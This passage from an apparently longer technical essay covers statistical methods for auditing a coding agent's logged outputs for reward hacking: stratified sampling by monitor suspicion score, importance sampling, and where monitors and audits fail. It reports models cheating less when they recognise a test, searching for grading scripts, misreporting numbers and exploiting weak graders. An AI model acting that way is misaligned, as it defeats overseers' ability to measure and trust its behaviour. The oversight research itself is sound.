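A simulation can also give a wrong estimate if the model notices that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. A test that the model recognises may therefore give too low a rate. It could also give too high a rate, since Hobbhahn also describes models searching for the grading script during tests, which could lead to more gaming.

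Replayed chats seem hard to tell from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. Reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 76% of runs on tests designed to measure reward hacking. Such tests therefore mostly measure how the model behaves when it is thinking about the grader, which it rarely does in ordinary chat. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, recommends remedies that include making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training data and suppressing models' awareness of being tested.

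Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reported an experiment with a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. When the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

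If the coding agent gamed 1 in 1,000 outputs in real use, and recognising a test lowered that rate by the same proportion, an audit of 3,000 test outputs would find no gaming about 54% of the time, instead of 5%.

Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 seemed unusually honest on the same author's benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs versus about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively concludes that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Some of its cheating was easy to miss. The model had misreported numbers used in its code, and the author at first mistook the grader's correct flags for false alarms.

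An auditor can't yet correct for test awareness with a simple multiplier. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the company says little or nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much. If awareness had prevented all misbehaviour in a random 43% of transcripts, the true rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one. But if models grow suspicious mainly when cheating is easy, which seems plausible because honeypots look contrived, the true rate could be many times higher.

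### How rare is too rare

OpenAI says that the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the auditor finds one case, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which is too wide to give more than a rough idea of how often the behaviour occurs. Estimating the rate to within about a factor of two would take ten cases, which would require 2 million replies on average.

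To detect rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. This still works only if some of the old conversations can provoke the failure. If a new agent's gaming relies on a tool that its predecessor didn't have, replaying the predecessor's sessions may never reveal it.

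## Stratified sampling: reviewing more of the suspicious outputs

Oversampling works for logged outputs too. The monitor has already given every output a suspicion score, so the auditor can divide the month's outputs by score into groups called strata and draw a separate random sample from each. The strata in the running example are the 20,000 flagged outputs and the 980,000 unflagged ones.

Let W be a stratum's share of all outputs, n the number of reviews in it, and k the number of gamed outputs those reviews find. The estimated gaming rate for the whole population is

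W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Suppose the auditor finds 26 gamed outputs among 661 flagged ones and 1 among 2,339 unflagged ones. The estimated gaming rate is 0.02 × 26/661 + 0.98 × 1/2,339, or 0.121%. Each gamed output found represents about 30 outputs if it was flagged and 419 if it was not. These multipliers are called sampling weights.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata, as long as the auditor fixes the strata and the number of reviews in each one in advance and reviews at least one output per stratum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. A random sample from a stratum has the stratum's true rate on average, and weighting the strata by their shares W gives the correct overall rate. Inaccurate monitor scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In *From Self-Confidence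 to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) stratified models' answers by the confidence the models reported, which was often far too high, and still recovered the models' accuracy with almost no bias.

The stratified estimate depends on random selection within each stratum. Choi and colleagues also calculate that, without random selection, finding 27 gamed outputs in 3,000 reviews shows only that the month's gaming rate is between 0.0027% and 99.7%, because nobody has reviewed the other 997,000 outputs.

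### Dividing the reviews between strata

The variance of the estimate is the sum over strata of W²S²/n, where W is the stratum's share of all outputs, S is the standard deviation within it, and n is the number of its outputs reviewed. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)). One more review in a stratum lowers its term by about W²S²/n². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor can lower the total variance by moving a review to the stratum with the larger reduction. The variance is therefore lowest when W²S²/n² is equal in every stratum, which means that n is proportional to W × S. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

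For flagged outputs, W × S is 0.02 × 0.196, or 0.0039. For unflagged outputs it is 0.98 × 0.0141, or 0.0139. Flagged outputs therefore get 22% of the budget, or 661 reviews, and unflagged outputs get 2,339. When gaming is rare, S is close to the square root of the gaming rate. Flagged outputs are 200 times as likely to be gamed as unflagged ones, so the auditor should sample them at about √200, or 14, times the rate.

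The table compares this with other ways to spend 3,000 reviews. The last column gives the upper bound if every review comes back clean.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Expected finds | Standard error, percentage points | Upper bound if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, about 60 | About 2,940 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.100% |
| 60 (proportional) | 2,940 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.100% |
| 661 (Neyman) | 2,339 | 27 | 0.032 | 0.126% |
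| 1,500 | 1,500 | 60 | 0.037 | 0.196% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 100 | 0.062 | 0.588% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 120 | No valid estimate | 98% or more |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by a factor of about 3.1. A plain random sample would need about 9,400 reviews to match that. Fixing the number of reviews of flagged outputs at their proportional share cuts the variance by only 3%. Assigning 2,500 reviews to flagged outputs works well for finding cases but gives a less precise estimate than a plain random sample.

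Stratifying does improve the estimate, but the results cluster around a few values, which the standard error doesn't show. The 2,339 unflagged reviews contain 0.47 gamed outputs on average, so about 63% of audits find none there and give a rate near 0.08%. Another 29% find one and give about 0.12%, and the rest give 0.16% or more. The average is right, at 0.0996%, but using the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors would be a mistake here.

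Neyman allocation also needs the gaming rates, which are what the audit is trying to find out. Old audits can supply rough values, and rough values are good enough. If the auditor guesses a tenth of the true rate for unflagged outputs, the split becomes 1,416 to 1,584 and the variance is still 2.5 times lower than for a random sample. A guess of one in a million, 200 times too low, leaves only 600 unflagged reviews and wipes out nearly all of the gain. (An auditor can also adjust the split during the audit, which needs extra care to avoid bias.)

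### Tests of allocation by model scores

Several studies from 2026 used a model's scores to choose which items humans should review. They took datasets with complete human labels or answer keys, hid most of the labels, and measured how close each method came to the full result.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated using scores to choose which outputs to label from using them to correct the estimate afterwards. Other work often mixes the two. Their clearest data came from 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers each. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic judge had scored it. They sorted each system's answers into ten strata by score and sampled 250 labels.

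Most of the reduction in error came from sampling proportionally from these strata. For one system, a random sample without strata had nearly three times the squared error. Across these systems and three datasets of human preferences, even the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% after stratification. An adjustment like PPI++ would therefore probably add little for an auditor who has already stratified by suspicion score.

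Unequal allocation was riskier. The researchers used the judge's scores to predict how much the human verdicts would vary in each stratum, then gave more labels to the strata with more predicted variation. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. For the system with the largest reduction, human verdicts did not vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so moving labels from those strata to others helped.

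In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top stratum were good, but people rejected 23% of them. The judge's confidence led the rule to cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5. With 100 answers in the stratum, this cut raises its contribution to the variance more than sixfold. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before computing the allocation reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

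That failure should worry an auditor of rare gaming, because the monitor is confident about 98% of the outputs. The simplest protection is a minimum number of reviews for every stratum, set without using the monitor's output.

Liu, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used the disagreement to estimate S for the larger model being tested. They then added 0.75 to every estimate so that strata with low estimates would not get too few labels. With 70 labels, their method cut squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one benchmark, its error was 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

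The constant 0.75 is too large for an audit of rare gaming. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so the constant dominates the formula and keeps the allocation close to proportional. For the coding agent, flagged outputs would get 74 reviews instead of 661.

Choi and colleagues found almost no benefit from Neyman allocation over proportional allocation. They used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions, which was 80.54%. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers of labels per stratum, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. A random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because it undersampled the few large strata that contained most of the answers.

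All these studies measured common outcomes, for which standard deviations differ little between strata. Strata with gaming rates of 2% and 50%, for example, have standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.5, a ratio of less than four. In the running example the ratio is 14, which is why unequal allocation helps so much more there.

### Why oversampling cannot improve a clean bound

Stratification helps an auditor find gaming and estimate its rate. It does not help an auditor who finds no gaming and wants the lowest possible upper bound on that rate, unless the auditor assumes something about what the monitor misses.

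The proof is short. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the gaming rates in the strata. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance that all the reviews are clean is at most

e^(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)).

The upper bound has to cover every set of rates that would produce a clean audit at least 5% of the time. For all of these, n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … is at most 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20. The overall gaming rate is W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …, which can also be written as

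(W₁/n₁) × n₁p₁ + (W₂/n₂) × n₂p₂ + …

Replacing every ratio W/n with the largest of them can only increase this sum, so the gaming rate is at most

3 × the largest W/n.

With Neyman allocation, the largest ratio is 0.98/2,339, for unflagged outputs, and the bound is 0.126%. A better calculation would not lower this bound meaningfully. If the monitor never flags the agent's one method of gaming, all the gaming is in the unflagged outputs, and at an overall rate of just over 0.125% the audit will still find no gaming 5% of the time.

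No other allocation can beat a random sample either. To get a bound below 3/n from n reviews, every stratum's ratio would have to be below 1/n. Every stratum would then need more than its proportional share of the reviews, which is impossible because the shares already add up to n. Proportional allocation is therefore the best option, and it gives the same 0.10% as a plain random sample. Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They find that proportional allocation gives the tightest error guarantee possible without assumptions about the strata, while Neyman allocation minimises the variance.

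Finding cases among the flagged outputs doesn't make the stratified upper bound tighter than the one from random sampling. Suppose the auditor finds 26 gamed outputs in the 661 flagged reviews and none in the 2,339 unflagged ones. A simple method allows a 2.5% chance of error in each stratum's upper limit and adds the two limits, weighted by W. The result is about 0.27%, slightly worse than the 0.258% from three cases in a random sample of 3,000. More than half of the 0.27% comes from the unflagged stratum, where the auditor found no cases.

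An operator who wants both the random sample's clean bound and the extra finds needs a larger review budget. Keeping the 2,940 reviews of unflagged outputs and doing 661 reviews of flagged ones takes 3,601 reviews, a fifth more than the current budget.

### What an assumption about the monitor buys

Suppose the auditor assumes that the monitor catches 80% of gaming, and finds none in 3,000 flagged outputs. The gaming rate among flagged outputs is then at most 0.1%. Flagged outputs are 2% of the total, so flagged gaming is at most 0.002% of all outputs. Dividing by 0.8 gives an upper bound on all gaming of 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. If the auditor instead reviewed 3,000 outputs chosen at random from the total and found no gaming, the upper bound would be 1 in 1,000.

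As with a cheap judge, the gain depends on recall. If the monitor's true recall is 2%, the bound returns to 1 in 1,000, because the monitor catches no more gaming than flagging 2% of outputs at random would.

To test the assumption on real traffic, the auditor has to sample unflagged outputs. In the running example, flagged gaming is 0.08% of all outputs, so a recall of at least 80% means that unflagged gaming is no more than 0.02% of all outputs. Ruling out a higher share takes about 14,700 clean reviews of unflagged outputs, nearly five months of the budget. The coding agent would almost certainly fail this test even though its monitor has a recall of 80%, because the reviews would contain about three gamed outputs on average.

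The stronger claim of 1 in 40,000 is far harder to check. It implies that no more than about 5 of the month's 980,000 unflagged outputs are gamed, and confirming that would take roughly 440,000 clean reviews. Testing recall with planted cases takes less work, but it covers only the kinds of gaming that the auditor thinks to plant. I expect most bounds much below 3/n to rest on an assumption that nobody has tested at the rates where it matters.

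### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem in lawsuits that require them to hand over every relevant document. They search millions of files with keywords or trained software, read the most promising ones, and then have to show that they haven't missed too many relevant ones. They check this with an elusion test, reviewing a random sample of the documents they discarded (the "null set"). The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute in which an order required this test, and the null set included both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had read and rejected. An auditor should likewise sample the flagged outputs that a first reviewer dismissed.

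*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A low elusion can be misleading when relevant cases are rare. The coding agent's monitor has an elusion of 0.02%, but flagging outputs at random would also give a low elusion, 0.1%. Multiplying elusion by the number of unreviewed outputs gives the number of missed cases, which has to be compared with the number found.

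The sample size lawyers customarily use is also much too small for rare gaming. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Even if 2,399 sampled unflagged outputs were all clean, about 1,220 of the other unflagged outputs could still be gamed, which is more gamed outputs than the coding agent produces in total.

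Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object to such margins of error for another reason. The margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but recall is a share of only the relevant documents, and the sample may contain very few of them. To estimate the monitor's recall to within five percentage points from a random sample, an auditor would need to find about 246 gamed outputs, which would take about 247,000 reviews.

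A court order in an American price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out a protocol close to the running example. Grossman signed it as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to manage such disputes. When software has excluded some documents, the order requires a review of 3,000 documents: 500 from those marked relevant, 500 from those a person read and rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case reviews them mixed together, without knowing each document's group or any earlier decision about it. The parties then estimate recall by scaling the number of relevant documents found in each sample up to the size of the group it came from.

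When gaming is rare, this design would give widely varying estimates of recall. Suppose true recall was 80%, and the auditor knew that the flagged outputs contained 800 gamed ones and reviewed 2,000 unflagged outputs. Two times out of three, those reviews would find no gaming, and estimated recall would be 100%. If they found one gamed output, it would stand for 490, and estimated recall would drop to 62%. Under the order, the recall estimate isn't decisive, and it also matters whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates. Auditors would do well to consider this too, since a single unflagged case of an unknown trick may matter more than its effect on the estimate.

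### METR's search for cheating by o3

METR's 2025 audit of OpenAI's o3 shows that reviewing only suspicious outputs can miss many attempts to cheat. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR first inspected runs with abnormally high scores, since successful cheating raises the score, and found cheating in three families of tasks. METR then read every o3 run in those families and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced unusual scores. An auditor who inspected only the high-scoring runs would have badly underestimated how often o3 tries to cheat, but would have missed less of the successful cheating.

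High scores did not help METR find reward hacking on HCAST, its collection of software tasks, because many of those tasks are pass or fail. METR instead used another model as a monitor and manually checked the runs it flagged. METR reported reward hacking in 0.7% of runs and warned that it may have missed some.

METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitor found four cases and the high-score rule found three, with two in common, so five cases were known. If the methods' misses were independent, a standard calculation (3 × 4 / 2) would put the total at six. The total could well be higher, because blatant cheating is probably easier for both methods to spot. The estimate is also rough because the counts are so small.

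A small pilot with OpenAI came closer to stratified sampling. METR built a classifier to look for cheating in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring instances and 10 chosen at random from the rest. The pilot was meant to check whether the classifier correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking, and METR confirmed that it had. Ten random instances were too few to show how much the classifier missed, because even if all ten were clean, about 700 of the others could have contained cheating.

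### Mistakes that bias the estimate

The most common mistake is probably to pool the reviews without weighting the strata. With Neyman allocation, the coding agent's auditor finds about 27 gamed outputs in 3,000 reviews, so the pooled rate would be 0.9%, which is nine times too high. The pooled rate would also rise whenever the auditor reviewed more flagged outputs, even if the agent hadn't changed. Anyone who publishes a stratified audit should give the counts and size for each stratum so that readers can recompute the estimate.

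If the auditor applies the weight but reviews only flagged outputs, the estimate is too low instead, at 0.08%, and the monitor's recall looks perfect.

Reviewers who can see the suspicion score may also check flagged outputs more carefully than unflagged ones, which makes the monitor seem better than it is. Grossman and Cormack say that when reviewers know or can guess the earlier verdict, there is no limit to how wrong the resulting estimate could be. An easy fix is to mix flagged and unflagged outputs in one unlabelled pile, as in the chicken case.

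Choosing the cut-off after seeing the verdicts is a subtler problem. Suppose an auditor reviews 3,000 random outputs, finds three gamed ones, and sets the cut-off just below the lowest of their three scores. Estimated recall is then 100%, but on average only three quarters of the agent's gamed outputs will score above the lowest of three random ones. At 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that recall is above 37%. Lewis and colleagues prove that a common rule in legal review has this flaw. Lawyers keep reading until the recall estimated from a sample reaches the target, then report that estimate, but the true recall at that point is typically below the target.

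Lewis and colleagues also give corrected stopping rules for legal review. For an audit, it is simpler to set the cut-off before any reviews or test it on a fresh sample. The auditor can look at all million suspicion scores while choosing the cut-off, because the scores don't reveal which outputs the reviewers will judge to be gamed. The auditor can also use more than two strata if each gets enough reviews. When Liu, Zou and colleagues split one dataset into 40 strata with only 100 labels, 30 of the strata got two labels each, and using half as many strata gave a lower error. An auditor can also avoid cut-offs entirely by giving every output its own chance of selection.

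## Importance sampling from logged outputs

Importance sampling gives each output a chance of selection that rises with its suspicion score, then weights the verdicts to correct for the unequal chances. A cut-off, by contrast, treats a barely flagged output the same as the most suspicious one. The method comes from simulation, and *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding in 1950.

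Let q be the probability that a single draw lands on a given output, so that the q's of all N outputs add up to 1. To make a draw, the auditor can lay the outputs end to end along a line of length 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its q, and pick a point on the line at random. Let y be 1 if a reviewer finds the output gamed and 0 if not. After n draws, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of the number of gamed outputs is

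(1/n) × (sum of y/q over the n draws),

and dividing by N gives the gaming rate.

The estimate is unbiased because the q's cancel. A draw lands on a particular output with probability q and contributes y/q, so on average that output contributes q × y/q = y. Adding these averages over the whole log gives the number of gamed outputs. The cancellation fails for an output whose q is zero, since no draw can land on it. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, states the condition as a positive chance of selection for everything that would add to the total. Honest outputs add nothing, so strictly only the gamed ones need a positive chance, but the auditor doesn't know which those are and has to give every output a positive chance.

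The Horvitz-Thompson estimate counts each distinct output once, however often it came up, and divides by π, the probability that the sample includes it at all:

sum of y/π over the distinct outputs in the sample.

It is unbiased for the same reason, with π in place of q. For n independent draws, π is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The formula also covers sampling without replacement, and it suits an operator who prefers to decide separately for each output, at random with a set probability, whether to sample it as the agent produces it. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) treats the stratified estimate as a special case, which it is.

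Neither the Hansen-Hurwitz nor the Horvitz-Thompson estimator always has the lower variance. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example of three farms that together produce 42 units of wheat. With two draws, both estimates average exactly 42, but the variance is 35 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146 for Horvitz-Thompson. *Comparison of the Horvitz-Thompson strategy with the Hansen-Hurwitz strategy* (Prabhu-Ajgaonkar, 1987) confirms that the ranking reverses with some designs that sample without replacement. In a log of a million outputs, few are drawn twice, so the two estimates are nearly equal.

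### Two designs for the coding agent

Suppose the auditor makes half of the 3,000 draws uniformly from the whole log and half from the flagged outputs. An unflagged output can come only from the uniform half, so its q is 0.5/1,000,000. A flagged output can come from either half, so its q is 0.5/1,000,000 + 0.5/20,000, which is 51 times as high. In the estimated total, a gamed output that the monitor missed counts as 667 outputs, and one that it flagged counts as 13, whichever half it came from.

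The variance of the estimated rate is

(1/n) × (sum of 1/(N²q) over all gamed outputs − p²),

where p is the true gaming rate. A gamed output with a very small q therefore adds a great deal. Here the standard error is 0.038 percentage points, compared with 0.058 for a plain random sample, and the 196 unflagged cases account for more than nine tenths of the variance.

If the auditor makes only 5% of the draws uniformly, reviewers find about 114 gamed outputs instead of 61, but the standard error rises to 0.115 points, twice that of a random sample. The table shows this trade-off for several values of λ, the uniform share of the draws.

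| Uniform share λ | Standard error, points | Chance of drawing no unflagged case | Effect of drawing one, points | Upper bound if every review is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.058 | 56% | 0.03 | 0.10% |
| 79% | 0.033 | 63% | 0.04 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.038 | 75% | 0.07 | 0.20% |
| 20% | 0.058 | 89% | 0.17 | 0.50% |
| 5% | 0.115 | 97% | 0.67 | 2.0% |

The break-even point of about 20% follows from the variances. The unflagged cases contribute a variance of roughly (1 − recall) × p/(λn), while a random sample's variance is roughly p/n, so oversampling lowers the variance only if λ exceeds the share of gaming that the monitor misses. With a monitor that has 95% recall, λ could be as low as just over 5%, but the auditor seldom knows the recall.

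Drawing a share λ of the sample uniformly at random limits the harm from a poor monitor. Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture and points out that each output's chance of selection is then at least λ times its chance in a random sample, so its weight is at most 1/λ times the uniform weight. Owen gives the resulting limit on the variance, which for a rare event is about 1/λ times the variance from a random sample. A useless monitor could therefore double the variance if half the draws are uniform, or multiply it by twenty if only 5% are.

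Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems. The coding agent's best value is higher, about 0.79, because its monitor leaves a fifth of the gaming scattered over 98% of the outputs. That value follows from a rule that Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) derive in *Needle in a Haystack* for a wide range of measurements. Under this rule, the best q for measuring a gaming rate is proportional to the square root of the output's probability of being gamed. With only two groups of outputs, this closely matches Neyman allocation and gives almost the same standard error. Finer scores could lower the standard error if they separate likely from unlikely gaming within each group.

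Marchant and Rubinstein also provide some of the best evidence that the approach works on rare cases. They evaluated classifiers on seven datasets with known labels, including one of credit card fraud and four of record matching. In five of the seven, positive cases were rarer than 1 in 500. On one record-matching dataset, uniform sampling and proportional stratification had at least ten times the squared error of methods that oversampled likely positives. Uniform sampling was competitive only on the less imbalanced datasets. They mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to estimates of a gaming rate. The gain also depended on the classifiers' scores. Fixed sampling probabilities did about as well as ones updated during sampling, but only where the scores were accurate to begin with.

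Sampling probabilities tuned to estimate one quantity can greatly increase the variance of estimates of another. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a sampling scheme that cut the variance of a small tail probability by a factor of 37 raised the variance of an ordinary average by a factor of 1,433. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* says that this problem generally keeps multi-purpose surveys from using unequal probabilities. An auditor runs the same risk by concentrating on outputs that look like test tampering and then using those reviews to estimate how often the agent overstates its success. The uniform draws limit the increase in variance for every kind of gaming, including kinds nobody considered when setting the probabilities.

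### Why the second design looks good

When 5% of draws are uniform, an audit contains 0.03 unflagged gamed outputs on average, so about 97% of audits contain none. In those audits, the flagged cases put the estimate near 0.08%, with an apparent standard error of 0.007 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.066% to 0.094%, which excludes the true rate of 0.0996%. In the remaining 3% of audits, a single unflagged case adds 0.67 percentage points and raises the estimate to about 0.75%, more than seven times the true rate.

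The estimate averaged over all audits still equals the true rate. But an operator who ran this audit every month would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first unflagged case, and would then probably suspect a data error. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in fewer than a third of audits.

An unbiased estimate can be far off in every sample, as a statisticians' joke retold in *Basu's elephants* (Sheen, 2024) shows. A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh only Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on an unbiased method, so they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4900. They pick Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. Had they picked Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times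 Jumbo's weight. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible estimates average to the correct total.

Making half the draws uniform reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Three audits in four still contain no unflagged case, and the usual interval contains the true rate only about six times in ten. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when such estimates converge as the event gets rarer and the sample grows. In an audit, the condition is that for nearly all gamed outputs, the amount that drawing the output once would move the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, must shrink towards zero. For the coding agent's unflagged cases, that fraction is not close to zero under any of the three schemes. It is about 0.3 in a random sample of 3,000, 0.7 with half the draws uniform and 6.7 with 5% uniform.

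### The bound after a clean audit

When every review is clean, the estimate is zero and the weights have nothing to act on. The auditor can still derive an upper bound from the uniform share. Each draw is uniform with probability λ, and a uniform draw finds a gamed output with probability p, so every draw has at least a λp chance of finding one. The chance that all n draws are clean is therefore at most

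(1 − λp)^n,

and setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound of about

3/(λn).

If half of the 3,000 draws are uniform, the bound is 0.2%, but if only 5% are uniform, it rises to 2%, the same as 150 random reviews alone would give. The other 2,850 draws, which come from flagged outputs, can't lower the bound because all the gaming might be in unflagged outputs.

The same reasoning helps when reviewers find gaming only among flagged outputs, as they usually will under the second design. As with strata, the auditor can calculate separate upper limits for flagged and unflagged gaming and add them. For the typical audit with 114 flagged cases, this gives an upper bound of about 2.6%, while the usual interval has an upper limit of 0.094%. The wider bound accurately reflects the uncertainty that remains after only 150 uniform draws from a million outputs.

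### Reading the effective sample size

Practitioners often check a weighted sample by computing its effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. It is calculated differently from the one for clustered outputs, though both express lost precision as a smaller sample. Owen uses it to catch a bad design in a simulation that estimates the chance of a ten-task software project taking more than 70 days. Quadrupling the typical duration of every task gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, and one run held 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked far better.

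A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. The value also depends heavily on which weights go into the formula. Over all 3,000 draws, the coding agent's effective sample size is about 1,530 when half the draws are uniform and 153 when 5% are. The second design does deserve distrust, but the value for the first understates its precision, since its variance is less than half that of a random sample. If the auditor uses only the gamed outputs that reviewers found, the second design nearly always looks perfect, because all 114 cases are flagged and have the same weight, which gives an effective sample size of 114. In the rare audit that includes an unflagged case, it drops to about 1.3.

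Even the version that uses every draw can fail. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) describes a population in which one point carries half the total and every other point has the same small weight. Until the sample includes that point, all the observed weights are equal, and any check based on them gives an ideal result even though the estimate misses half the total. The paper also shows that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. Hesterberg had warned that excessive weights may be "impossible to diagnose" from a sample, because the sample may contain no points from the neglected region.

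The same thing could happen with finely graded suspicion scores. Suppose the agent uses a trick in 200 outputs that look exceptionally clean to the monitor, and their low scores make each one a thousandth as likely to be drawn as in a random sample. Then 3,000 draws have a 0.06% chance of including any of them, and missing them doesn't change the effective sample size.

Unlike someone running a simulation, an auditor of logged outputs has the complete log and knows every q before the first review. The auditor can therefore find the smallest q and compute 1/(Nq), the largest weight that any output could have relative to a random sample. The upper bound after a clean audit is about 3/n times that weight. In this example the largest weight is 1,000 and the bound is 100%, which is uninformative and a clear sign to add uniform draws.

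### Prediction-powered inference

Suspicion scores can also enter the estimate itself, as in the PPI++ adjustment for an AI judge. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists with many machine predictions and few measurements. The method starts from the predictions and uses the measurements to correct them. With verdicts of 0 or 1 and scores on the same scale, the estimated gaming rate from a random sample of reviews is

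average score over all outputs + average of (verdict − score) over the reviewed outputs.

If the monitor's scores are half a point too high on average, the first term is half a point too high and the second term averages half a point below zero. These biases cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the monitor is inaccurate. Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. If the draws have unequal probabilities, the auditor multiplies each correction by 1/(Nq).

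PPI++ multiplies every score by a constant, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. Its precision depends on how closely the scores match the verdicts. For the coding agent, if the monitor scores flagged outputs at 4% and unflagged ones at 0.02%, which are their true gaming rates, the variance is only 3% lower than with a random sample. The gain is small because each verdict is either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated score of 4% predicts it poorly.

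The auditor should also keep the reviewed outputs away from anyone tuning the monitor. A monitor fitted to the verdicts on those outputs would be more accurate on them than on the rest of the log, so the correction would be too small.

A more accurate monitor would make the estimate more precise, but it would also make one failure harder to see. Suppose a new monitor gives a score of 1 to exactly the 800 gamed outputs that the old one flagged, and 0 to everything else, including 196 gamed outputs that use tricks it can't detect. In 56% of random samples of 3,000, none of the 196 appears. Every reviewer's verdict then matches the monitor's score, so the correction is zero and the estimated gaming rate is 0.08%, with an apparent error of zero. The million scores can't reveal the missed tricks, because the monitor scores those outputs as honest, and the correction can account only for mistakes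 that reviewers saw.

The auditor can correct the interval by calculating a separate upper bound for the gaming that the monitor misses, as for an audit that finds no gaming. If 3,000 random reviews find no missed cases, that bound is 0.1%. Adding the 0.08% that the monitor catches gives an upper bound of 0.18% for all gaming. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their standard interval becomes reliable as the number of reviews grows, but when gaming is rare, its reliability depends on how many missed cases the sample contains. Here, 3,000 reviews would find an average of 0.6 missed cases, and finding an average of ten would take about 51,000 reviews.

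## Adaptive sampling and deciding when to stop

Every audit described so far fixes its sampling probabilities and its number of reviews before anyone reads an output. In practice, verdicts arrive day by day, and an auditor will want to use them to choose which outputs to review next or to stop earlier or later than planned. Either change can distort the estimated gaming rate, and changing when to stop can also let a bad agent pass more often than the stated 5%.

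### A pilot followed by reallocation

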